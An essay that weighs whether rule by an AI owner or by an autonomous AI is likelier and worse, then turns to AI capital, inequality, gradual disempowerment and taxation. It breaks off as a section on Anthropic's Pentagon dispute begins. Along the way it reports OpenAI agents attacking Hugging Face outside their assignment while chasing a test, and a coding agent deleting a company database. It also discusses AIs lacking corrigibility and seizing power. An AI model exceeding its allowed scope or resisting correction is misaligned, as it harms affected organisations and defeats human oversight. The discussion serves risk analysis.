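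## Whether rule by an owner or by an AI is likelier, and which would be worse

If a company head tried to seize power with AI, either they or the AI could end up in charge. Making AI systems more obedient reduces the risk of an AI takeover but gives a would-be dictator a more reliable tool. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely each kind of ruler is and how badly each would rule.

### Can an AI serve only one person?

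One argument for expecting an AI to end up in charge comes from an imaginary dialogue about a "Musk-maximizer", a superintelligent AI built to do whatever Elon Musk wants. If Musk told it to make Mars habitable, the job would take enormous resources, and an AI that followed his words literally might use up the Earth to get them. He could tell it to leave enough for people to live on, but the AI would still have to decide how much is enough.

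Suppose the AI instead tries to do what Musk means. It has to know whether he would cut down half of California's redwoods to reach Mars a few months sooner, and what he would want done about anyone who tried to stop the logging. Asking him about every such choice would slow the work greatly, so the AI has to predict his answers. But his answers may depend on how the question is worded, and he may give an order while drunk that he would later regret. A superintelligence could also change what he wants by talking to him. If it didn't care what kind of person he became, it could turn him into someone who gave only convenient orders, and then the AI would be ruling through him.

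To serve Musk well, the AI would have to care about what he would want if he thought clearly and were the person he wishes to be. AI theorists call this standard "coherent extrapolated volition" when it applies to all of humanity. Anyone who could build an AI that met this standard for one man would have solved most of the alignment problem. Making the AI serve him alone might then be easy, or it might be harder than making it serve everybody. The sceptic in the dialogue concludes that most people who try to rule the world through a superintelligence will lose control of it and die with everyone else.

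This conclusion depends on a near miss being almost as bad as a complete failure. That is plausible if a system remakes a planet while nobody checks its work, but less plausible if an owner gives smaller orders and corrects mistakes as they appear. Current systems also have bigger faults than taking orders too literally. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July recognised that the company was outside their assignment but attacked it anyway. An owner who wants to rule through AI therefore has to make it care about his wishes as well as understand them.

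### Repression needs weaker AI

The main reply is that a ruler doesn't need a superintelligence to stay in power. A dictator needs to find opponents and have forces willing to arrest or kill them, and AI that searches everyone's messages, recognises faces and guides armed drones would do much of this. An AI that set out to exterminate humanity would have to defeat every government on Earth, which is much harder. If AI gains these abilities in order of difficulty, it will be able to enforce lasting repression before it is able to cause human extinction.

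Repression can also succeed despite errors that would ruin the Mars project. If a surveillance system wrongly flags one person in a hundred as a dissident, the police may lock up many innocent people without endangering the regime. The dictator can give the system a narrow task, check some of the results and replace it if it fails, so he doesn't need an AI that understands his deepest wishes.

The sceptic accepts much of this, and agrees that AI already helps governments monitor and censor people. But he doubts that a few people could use superintelligence to rule forever. The reply also fits governments better than private owners, because a government already has police and prisons, while a company head would first have to take control of a state. So the two arguments are compatible. AI-assisted repression may well come first, and a regime that later built a superintelligence would still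 have to align it.

Some people go further and deny that autonomous AI is a danger at all. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into steps, attributes to eight speakers the view that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from human misuse. The Hugging Face attack counts against this view because nobody at OpenAI ordered it, but it doesn't show that an AI could take over a country. In a 2023 review quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rose Hadshar concluded that the evidence doesn't justify near-certainty in either direction about whether AI systems that seek power against human wishes threaten humanity's survival.

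### What 272 experts expected

Experts rated the two dangers on the same scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers between rounds after seeing one another's answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

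The experts considered 24 risks but rated the severity only of those they said they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming no new precautions against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

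| | Power centralization | AI pursuing its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who claimed relevant knowledge | 80 | 125 |
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 | No more than 3.44 |
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 18% | About 17% |
| Chance of catastrophe with precautions | 11% | 9% |

The difference of one percentage point under business as usual means very little, because the 95% confidence interval for power centralization runs from 12.1% to 24.8% and a different group of experts rated each risk. When all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, 23.5% picked power centralization, making it second behind weapons and cyberattacks. AI pursuing its own goals was not among the top five.

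An expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. But the ratings give little support to this. Precautions lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from power centralization by seven points, compared with eight for AI pursuing its own goals. Saeri and colleagues note that safeguards built into a model can't change a market that favours the largest companies, which is a reason to expect the two risks to need different remedies. They suggest competition policy and labour protections to address the market problem.

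These figures cover more than the chances of a dictatorship or an AI takeover. The definition of power centralization includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. One expert justified a rating by noting that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Another cited a coding agent that deleted a company's database as an example of AI pursuing its own goals. Under either heading, a financial loss of over $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if no government fell.

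The percentages may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they used a threshold of 800 million deaths, a much stricter definition that would lower anyone's estimate. A reader of the forum post announcing the results, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If the answer is very little, the experts may have attributed to AI some dangers that would exist without it.

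### The case against human rulers

The Delphi study's severity scale stops at catastrophe, so it can't show whether rule by an owner or by an AI would be worse if both were catastrophic. Davidson (2025) tries to compare the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson begins by comparing the average character of people and AI models. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. AI developers reward their models for being helpful, harmless and honest. They can also watch a model during training, including some of its reasoning, much more closely than a society can watch a person. Davidson found the models of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than people generally are.

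He also thought this might not last, because he expected future models to learn mostly from automated tasks, such as programming, where the reward depends on success. That could give a model a strong desire to solve hard problems, or an aversion to a clock showing that it was running late. A world organised around such drives might contain little that people value. The agents in the July attack somewhat resembled such a model, since they were mainly trying to pass a test.

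Cruelty is a stronger argument against human rulers. A dictator may want revenge or enjoy other people's suffering. An AI with a strange goal might kill everyone because they were in the way, but it would have no reason to torture them. Anyone who thinks prolonged torture is worse than death could therefore prefer an indifferent AI to a sadistic human, even if the AI were more likely to kill them.

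Davidson also gives great weight to competence. He thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to mishandle threats from rivals, or a dangerous technology that let a few people destroy civilisation. An AI able to take over the world would probably be too clever to make such mistakes. But he concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Anyone who had used AI to conquer the world would have excellent advice available, so the competence argument applies only to a ruler who ignored that advice.

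### Which humans and which AIs seize power

A fair comparison is between the humans and the AI systems that would actually take over the world, and both are probably worse than the average of their kind. Davidson points out that this selection could reverse the ranking of whether human or AI rule would be worse. People know roughly how much human values vary but are much less sure what a future AI will value, so the worst plausible AI may be much worse than the worst plausible human.

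To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose every possible ruler has a score for how good their values are. Human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (spread) of 1. AI scores follow one with a better average, 1, but a standard deviation of 2. If only those scoring below −1.5 seize power, about 7% of the humans and 11% of the AI systems do so.

The average score below a cut-off equals the overall average minus the standard deviation times a ratio. The ratio is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share of the curve below it. For humans, the cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations below average, which gives 0 − 1 × (0.1295 ÷ 0.0668), or about −1.9. For AI, it is 1.25 standard deviations below average, which gives 1 − 2 × (0.1826 ÷ 0.1056), or about −2.5. The AI systems that seize power are therefore worse on average than the humans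 who do, even though AI systems are better overall.

Davidson then rejects the assumption behind this result, that someone seizes power because of bad values. He thinks the decision depends more on whether someone respects the law and other people's freedom than on what they ultimately want. An AI that wanted only to cure diseases might take over the world to cure them sooner. Such an AI would lack corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Some researchers believe corrigibility is unnatural for a capable system with long-term goals. If they are right, developers might give an AI good values and still fail to make it obedient.

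In the extreme case, disobedience is unrelated to values. The humans who seize power then have average human values, which score 0, and the AI systems that seize power have average AI values, which score 1, so the AI is now the better ruler. The truth probably lies between the two extremes. The table keeps the same shares of humans and AI systems seizing power, and changes only how closely willingness to seize power is correlated with bad values.

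| What leads to a seizure of power | Average score of human rulers | Average score of AI rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad values alone (correlation of 1) | −1.9 | −2.5 |
| Partly bad values (correlation of 0.5) | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Disobedience unrelated to values (correlation of 0) | 0 | 1 |

With these numbers, the ranking changes at a correlation of about 0.66. The correlation may also be higher for humans than for AI. Davidson expects a human who seizes power to be self-obsessed and to have the dark triad traits of narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people. If the correlation were 1 for humans, AI rulers would be worse only if theirs were above about 0.85.

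But the result also depends on assuming that AI has the better average. If both averages were 0 and a score below −1.5 still marked the worst values, the AI rulers would be worse at any positive correlation the two groups shared, because AI has the larger spread. Davidson's conclusion therefore relies heavily on developers continuing to train models to be kind, and his own forecast about automated training is a reason to doubt that they will.

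### Objections on LessWrong

Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Several commenters doubted that we can learn much about how an AI would rule from the good behaviour of current models. One pointed out that people talk more nicely than they act, and that AI systems have not yet faced the same temptations. Another had seen tests in which Anthropic's Claude seemed more altruistic and cooperative than a typical Westerner, but noted that Claude had no money to lose.

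Readers also disagreed about whether humans would understand an AI's goals. Davidson thinks they would, because people and AI systems divide the world into similar concepts. A critic replied that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. Another reader objected that this shows only that AI systems may not care about what people tell them to care about, not that their goals would be alien. The critic called this reasonable and added that, in simple cases, researchers can usually work out what a system has learned, such as to look for measuring rulers in medical images instead of tumours. The critic expected this to get harder as systems grow more complex, but said this was only an intuition. An AI with a goal that humans understand, such as filling the world with measuring rulers, could still be as deadly as one with a goal they don't understand.

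The most serious objection is that hardly any competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas many of the goals an AI might acquire by accident would lead to extinction. One commenter replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test human restraint, because conquerors have needed other people to fight and work for them. Hitler protected his inner circle while murdering millions, and he might have killed almost everybody if he could have replaced anyone with a machine.

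The critic replied that most of what people want, beyond physical comfort, involves other people, so a tyrant who wants to be loved or feared needs humans for that. The other commenter thought AI companions might do this better, since developers could make them funnier and more attractive than any human. Both are guessing about a situation with no precedent. But the critic has the better argument about extinction specifically, because a ruler with human desires has at least some reason to keep people alive, while an AI may have none.

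The comparison also changes if its purpose is to decide whether to work on alignment. Such work makes the most difference where alignment would otherwise narrowly fail, so one commenter suggests comparing a world where alignment barely failed with one where it barely succeeded. An AI that narrowly missed its training goals is more likely to have kept some human values than one whose training went completely wrong, so the AI takeover in this comparison would be milder than the average one.

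### Whether people could recover

A human ruler might improve. Davidson argues that many bad people behave badly because it helps them get what they want, and that a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from hurting anyone. That may be true of a greedy ruler, but it doesn't apply to a cruel one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with so much power.

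A human ruler also dies. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after its dictator, Francisco Franco, died. But a regime can outlast its ruler, and North Korea has passed from Kim Il Sung to his son and then to his grandson. AI could make this more common. A robot army might keep enforcing a dead ruler's orders, with no generals who could decide to change course. Advanced medicine might also keep the ruler alive for much longer. Even so, people who survive under a tyrant have some chance of a better government one day, and extinction would end that chance.

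*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over the future of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. A concentration of power does not meet this standard by itself. If three companies owned all the advanced AI in the world but courts could still break them up, the problem would be serious but reversible. Likewise, giving an AI system authority over hospitals or armies becomes a permanent loss only when people can no longer take that authority back.

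A powerful and misaligned AI does not guarantee catastrophe either. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) looks for conditions under which people might avoid it. In the most favourable case, humans can still punish the AI. In the second, the AI is too strong to punish but must compete with other AI systems for what humans produce. In the third, it has no rivals. In the bleakest, a powerful AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

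Human rulers have often had a stake in their subjects' welfare because they depended on them. An owner who depended only on machines would have much less need to keep other people healthy or content. The difference between that owner and an indifferent AI would then depend largely on whether the owner cared about other people.

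## Ownership of AI capital when labour loses its value

An owner could come to depend only on machines without taking over a government. If AI systems and robots did most of the work, most income would go to their owners as ordinary profits and dividends. Other people would lose their wages, and with them the power to strike or resign. This could happen without anyone planning it or breaking a law.

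The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or some other shock interrupts it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcast host, say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which machines can replace workers.

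### Why the owners' share might rise

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. In developed countries it has historically ranged from 20% to 40%. Machines needed people to run them, so the share didn't rise steadily as societies built more machines. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so extra hammers earn their owners less, while people who can use them earn more. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to the owners of oases in a desert. Each can charge a high price while water is scarce, but if they all keep digging wells, the price falls so far that together they earn less.

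The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Economists often assume that this number, σ, is constant and that competition pays workers and owners what they add to output. The capital share is then:

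capital share = aK^ρ ÷ (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, both set to 1 at the start, and a is the weight of capital in production. If a is 0.4, the capital share starts at 40%. Suppose capital then grows a hundredfold while labour stays the same. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and K^ρ is 10, so the capital share rises to 4 ÷ 4.6, or about 87%. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and K^ρ is 0.01, so the share falls to 0.004 ÷ 0.604, which is less than 1%.

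| Elasticity | Capital share at the end | Total wages | Total income of owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.7 times as high | 97% lower |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 | 87% | 4.6 times as high | 46 times as high |

Wages rise in every row because these workers are still useful for something. Even when machines can easily replace them, the workers become richer than before, but much poorer relative to the owners. If machines could do every job, a worker could charge no more than a machine would cost for the same work, and wages might fall too.

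Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to rise above 1 once AI and robots are capable enough, and capital's share of income to approach 100%. They accept that this would break with the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy.

### Why the owners might be few

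A high capital share would do little harm if everyone owned the same amount of capital. But the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of household-owned shares in public companies, and the poorest 50% own 1%. About half of that poorest group's wealth is in housing, and cheap houses don't help produce chips or robots.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

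Inequality would keep growing if the largest fortunes also grew faster than the rest. Suppose one owner starts with 1% of the world's wealth and increases it by 30% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 10%. Everyone else starts with 99 times as much as the owner, and that ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.10 each year, so the owner holds half the world's wealth after ln 99 ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.10) years, or about 27. If the owner's wealth grows by 15% a year instead, this takes about 103 years, and at 11% it takes more than 500.

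So the argument depends on a large gap in growth that lasts for decades. Trammell and Patel give several reasons to expect one. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, and usually only large investors can buy into these companies while they are growing fastest. Families can use trusts to stop their heirs from spending the money. Once wages no longer matter, a family that spends its fortune can't earn it back.

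But a fortune that size would have trouble growing so much faster than everyone else's. Someone who owned a quarter of the world's wealth would own a large part of every market and run out of unusually good investments. The trend towards private ownership can also reverse. Trammell and Patel complained in December 2025 that ordinary savers could not invest directly in xAI. Savers can now buy shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI, and in Anthropic, though early investors had already made their largest gains.

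### How far the share could rise

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht thinks capital's share of income may well rise, but doubts that it will approach 100%. He points out that investors add machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's model makes this year's obsolete, and he considers a loss of 30% a year plausible. The progress that lets machines replace workers therefore also makes the machines more expensive to own.

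The earlier example, with the elasticity still at 2, shows how much this matters. Suppose a machine that costs $100 earns $40 a year at first, and that as machines multiply, the earnings of each one fall towards $16 but never below it. If machines lose 10% of their value each year and investors want a 3% return, each machine has to earn $13 a year. Machines always earn more than that, so investors keep building them and the capital share approaches 100%. If machines lose 30% a year, each has to earn $33, so investors stop once the number of machines has doubled, with a capital share of about 48%.

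These results assume no further technological progress after the initial change. Steady improvement could keep new machines profitable for longer, and buildings and power lines last much longer than chips. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger, so a capital share of 60% or 70% seems at least as plausible as one near 100%. Workers would still have some power at 60% or 70%, since a strike could stop a third of production. But owners can have great influence over a country without receiving all of its income.

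Inequality alone might not matter much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, says he would happily live in a world where he was a thousand times richer and other people owned galaxies. He takes more seriously the investor Paul Graham's worry that rich people turn their wealth into political power by buying news media or swaying elections. The AI industry's election spending in 2026 shows that rich people try to do this and that voters can still defeat them.

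### Governments that don't need their citizens

Voters may lose some of this power if the state stops depending on them. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and power, governments and companies invest in ordinary people because those people make them rich. A state needs educated workers to tax and citizens to serve in its army, and a company needs skilled staff. Once AI does the work, schools and hospitals bring the state no return, so it has less reason to pay for them.

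The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. Most states today are in a different position because corporate taxes supply only a small share of their revenue. In 2022 that share was about 11.5% in the average OECD country and 6.5% in the United States. If a few AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, it would have to please them more than anyone else.

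Oil has not always had this effect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway was a working democracy before it found oil, and it still is.

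*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) uses a formal model to explain part of the difference. If nothing limits a leader's power before resource revenue arrives, the leader has little reason to accept limits afterwards. For AI, this suggests that taxes, courts and voting rights will be easier to strengthen while governments still depend on workers.

Retired people are a counterexample to the simplest form of the curse. Few of them work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care because they vote. But they also have the support of workers, who have retired parents and expect to grow old themselves. A population in which nobody worked would have no such allies. Its votes would count only as long as officials, police and soldiers, or the machines that replaced them, upheld the result.

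Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. Redistribution might become easier, because the government would no longer have to let people keep their earnings to encourage work. They also suggest that people's ability to destroy things might give them influence even if nobody needs their labour. A reader replied that biological weapons mainly endanger humans, so a state run by machines would have less to fear from them. A government that did fear such weapons would also have a reason to watch its people more closely or reduce their number. This reply is strong because earlier democracies rested on workers who could stop production without killing anyone, and a threat of mass murder is a poor substitute for that power.

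### Owners who lose control too

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the owners of AI capital might lose control of it. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, shopping or going on strike, and because they need people's work. A system that fails to keep people alive and reasonably content eventually loses that work and collapses. AI could remove the need for people's work, and people without wages would also have less money with which to influence these systems.

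Competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI. A company whose managers check every AI decision will be slower than a rival that lets its AI choose suppliers, hire and invest. Investors then move their money to the faster company. After many such choices, the owners may still legally own everything while AI systems decide what the economy produces, at a speed and scale that nobody can follow. This can happen without any AI system deceiving or disobeying its company.

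In a milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Most economic activity might go into building vast computing facilities for purposes that mean nothing to humans. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even as the economy grows. Protections in one area might fail because companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

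This is a third risk, separate from owner control and autonomous AI, because it can arise without any owner seeking the power or any AI system having a hidden goal. It would eventually harm the owners too. Arresting a chief executive would not help, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough either. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

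Handing control of capital to AI systems would differ from the delegation that pension savers already practise. A saver who lets a fund manager choose her shares still owns them, she can compare the fund's returns with other funds' and move her money, and a court can punish the human managers. An owner whose AI systems outperformed every human could take back control only by accepting lower returns than competitors who left their AI systems in charge.

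A monopolist could keep people in charge of decisions more easily than ten competing companies could, since it would have no rival to lose customers to. Breaking up a dominant AI company would reduce owner-control risk but might therefore speed up gradual disempowerment. Leaving the company intact might slow disempowerment, but the owner-control risk would remain because a single owner who keeps people in charge also chooses those people.

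### What the evidence shows so far

The income statistics give only weak support to these forecasts. Trammell and Patel report that the capital share of the American nonfarm business sector has risen to as much as 44%, above its historical range. But much of the rise came in the early 2000s, long before current AI. A falling labour share also doesn't prove that machines are replacing workers. A 2020 study by the economist Simcha Barkai found that the shares of labour and capital had both fallen while pure profits rose, which suggests that companies had the market power to charge high prices. Better evidence for Trammell and Patel's forecast would be companies building many more machines without each machine earning less.

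AI ownership is much more concentrated in some markets than in others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares them using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market with ten equal companies scores 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. American regulators consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

| Market | Index in August 2026 |
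|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 10,000 |

Ownership can be concentrated even when the score is low. If three companies of equal size held two-thirds of a market and countless tiny ones held the rest, the index would be about 1,480. Regulators set their threshold to protect customers from high prices, and three companies might compete hard on price while sharing an interest in low taxes. Akimitsu also points out that American competition law can't reach the most concentrated markets, because foreign or state owners control them.

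The figures are evidence against the idea that one AI developer is about to own everything. Customers spread their use of frontier models across a dozen companies. If one company had far better models than the others, most customers would probably have moved to it, so the leader's rivals seem to be fairly close behind. This evidence is indirect, because customers also care about price and a developer may keep its best system for itself.

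Competition between AI developers may also shift profits away from them. Trammell and Patel note that people who shipped goods by rail gained more from railways than the railways' owners did. If AI models become cheap and similar, the gains could go to the businesses that use them or to the owners of the scarce equipment needed to run them.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital, with the same rules in every country. In the compounding example, a yearly wealth tax of about 15% would stop the owner whose wealth grows by 30% from becoming richer relative to everyone else. If the owner's wealth grew by 15%, a tax of about 4% would be enough. These rates hold if the tax doesn't change how the owner invests.

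It probably would, because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one country raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The second country would take about ten years to reach twice the capital of the first at a 5% return, but only one year at the 100% return that very fast automation might bring. Factories that don't need workers could also go almost anywhere, and a tax haven that attracted enough of them might become too strong for other countries to punish.

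Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers. In his model, savers who can't get the return they want after tax spend their money instead. Companies then have fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. A tax that raises the return companies must pay by 1% lowers wages by about 0.7% when the capital share is 40%, and by about 6.7% when it is 87%. Workers bear the whole cost in this model, so giving them all the revenue would at most make up for their loss.

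This is a good reason to be careful while most people still earn wages. It is weaker for people who have already lost their jobs, since they gain from the payments and have no wages to lose. If almost nobody earned wages any more, the tax would reduce growth, and the government would have to weigh that against leaving people with nothing.

The timing of a tax matters too. *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel, 2024) describes a dilemma in taxing capital. According to a much-cited theorem, the best tax rate is zero before anyone has decided how much to save. Once people have saved, a tax on their existing wealth can't discourage that past saving. But people who see a government tax old fortunes heavily may expect it to tax new ones the same way, and so save less.

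Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Trammell and Patel added a note in January 2026 saying that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. It would support people without work, but capital would still end up in very few hands. They favour large taxes on inheritances because people seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own. Mowshowitz replies that these taxes may raise little if advanced medicine keeps the rich from dying. Land can't move abroad, but natural resources earn only about 5% of global income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

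Dario Amodei makes milder proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He first recommends slowing job losses, for example with tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance for people who have to take worse-paid work. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he suggests a universal basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. These taxes would fall partly on his own company and fortune, but he doesn't suggest rates. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone their own investments.

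How affordable such a programme is depends heavily on growth. Paying 340 million Americans $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, roughly a third of all capital income in a $30 trillion economy where the capital share is 40%. If the economy tripled in size and the capital share rose to 70%, the same payments would take less than 7% of capital income. Mowshowitz therefore expects a very small tax to be enough in a fully automated world, provided a government under human control can still collect it.

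### Public funds and promises to share

A government could also own part of the AI industry and pay the returns to its citizens. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. A public fund that held AI shares would avoid the need to tax profits each year, though the government would first have to buy the shares or require companies to hand them over.

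The payments would be small at first. A fund that owned 10% of a $2 trillion company, about what Anthropic was worth when trading in its shares began, would hold shares worth $200 billion. If it paid out 5% of that each year, each American would receive about $29 a year. The fund would matter much more if AI companies grew to many times their present size, which is also when citizens would need it most.

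A windfall commitment is a company's promise to give away part of any enormous profits it later makes. OpenAI adopted something close to this in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit. The 2025 reorganisation replaced the cap with a 26% stake for the nonprofit and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

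The new arrangement is worth more to the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, because the nonprofit's stake gains value from the start. Under the old one, the nonprofit might have received very little in that case but most of the money if OpenAI came to dominate the economy. The promise was designed for OpenAI dominating the economy, so the change weakened it in that case. Anthropic's founders can choose who gets the money they have pledged.

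An early promise to share future profits has one advantage over a tax: a company that doesn't expect to earn trillions loses little by agreeing to share them. But by the time the company has to pay, it may be powerful enough to change the terms, so an outside party must be able to enforce the promise.

### Bargaining over data

People might also demand payment for what AI companies need from them. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that journalists, researchers, artists and other groups should negotiate together over the use of their work. A single journalist has almost no bargaining power, because a model trained without her articles would be about as good. A group that represented most of a country's journalists could demand a better price.

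Such groups would also negotiate over how companies used their work. Vincent and colleagues want agreements to cover payment, limits on products built with the data, and reports on how the data is used. A group of doctors might license medical records for diagnosis but forbid insurers from using the resulting model to reject customers. Governments would have to help, because competition law could treat writers who set terms together as an illegal cartel, and Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for clear exemptions.

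The plan depends on companies continuing to need new human data, but developers have already collected much of what people have published, and they increasingly train models on automated tasks that need no human examples. The groups would also have to stop companies from getting the same information from someone outside the agreement. The groups are therefore likely to have the most power now, and to do best with information that keeps changing, such as news and medical records.

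### A share of the income or a say in decisions

A basic income would keep people out of poverty but would leave the owners in charge. Someone living on $1,000 a month from a tax on AI profits could not strike against the company that paid the tax. For this reason, Trammell and Patel want to redistribute capital itself, so that people own some of what produces their income.

Even shares may not give people a say, since a public fund could own a large part of SpaceX or Anthropic without being able to outvote the founders. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving workers both income and votes when he ran for president in 2019. His plan would have required large companies to transfer at least 20% of their stock to employees over time and let employees elect 45% of the board. The plan would work less well at a company that had replaced nearly all its employees with AI, because few people would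 be left to receive the shares or elect the directors. A version for an automated economy would have to give these rights to the public.

Money and influence support each other. People with an independent income can pay for lawyers, newspapers and political campaigns, and people with votes can protect their income. But for limiting power that nobody can check, a few seats on an AI company's board may be more useful than a large dividend, because directors can demand information and object to a decision before the company carries it out.

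*The Intelligence Curse* proposes keeping people useful for as long as possible. It recommends tools that help people work better instead of replacing them, and cheap ways for small businesses to adapt models to their own knowledge. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to rely on this permanently, because the more a worker earns, the more a company can save by building a machine to do the job. Delaying the replacement of workers could still be valuable if governments used the time to pass the taxes and voting rules that would be harder to pass later.

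Taxing AI companies or giving employees and the public a say in running them would do little to restrain an autonomous AI. A tax doesn't change the goals a model has learned, and a system that escapes human control has no reason to respect shareholders' rights. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, compares relying on property law in that situation to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon and waving it at the sea. Directors chosen by employees or the public could vote to shut down a model that behaved suspiciously, but the vote would only work while the model still obeyed.

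Public ownership might even make a shutdown harder. If every citizen received a large monthly payment from AI profits, stopping a profitable model would cut everyone's income, and voters might prefer to believe the model was safe. A fund could reduce this problem by investing in many industries and keeping its payments steady, so that turning off one company's systems would not immediately leave anyone short of money.

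Spreading control of AI more widely involves a similar tradeoff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which lists takeover by humans and takeover by AI as separate dangers, recommends distributing data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. This makes it harder for one owner to dominate, but lets more people build or release a system that nobody can control. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that danger and calls for better defences, such as more secure software and monitoring for new diseases, because it considers confining AI to one government project the most likely way to make citizens powerless.

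Amodei addresses the two problems separately. He would use taxes and income support to spread the gains from AI, and would have independent experts test powerful models for loss of control before release. The government could then block a model that failed, however widely its profits were shared.

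## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

A government that can block an AI company's models can also punish the company for refusing its demands. Anthropic would not let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. Because of this refusal, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) barred the company from its supply chain in 2026. The dispute is a test of whether moving power from a company's owners to the state makes that power easier to check or only changes who holds it.

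### From contract talks to blacklist

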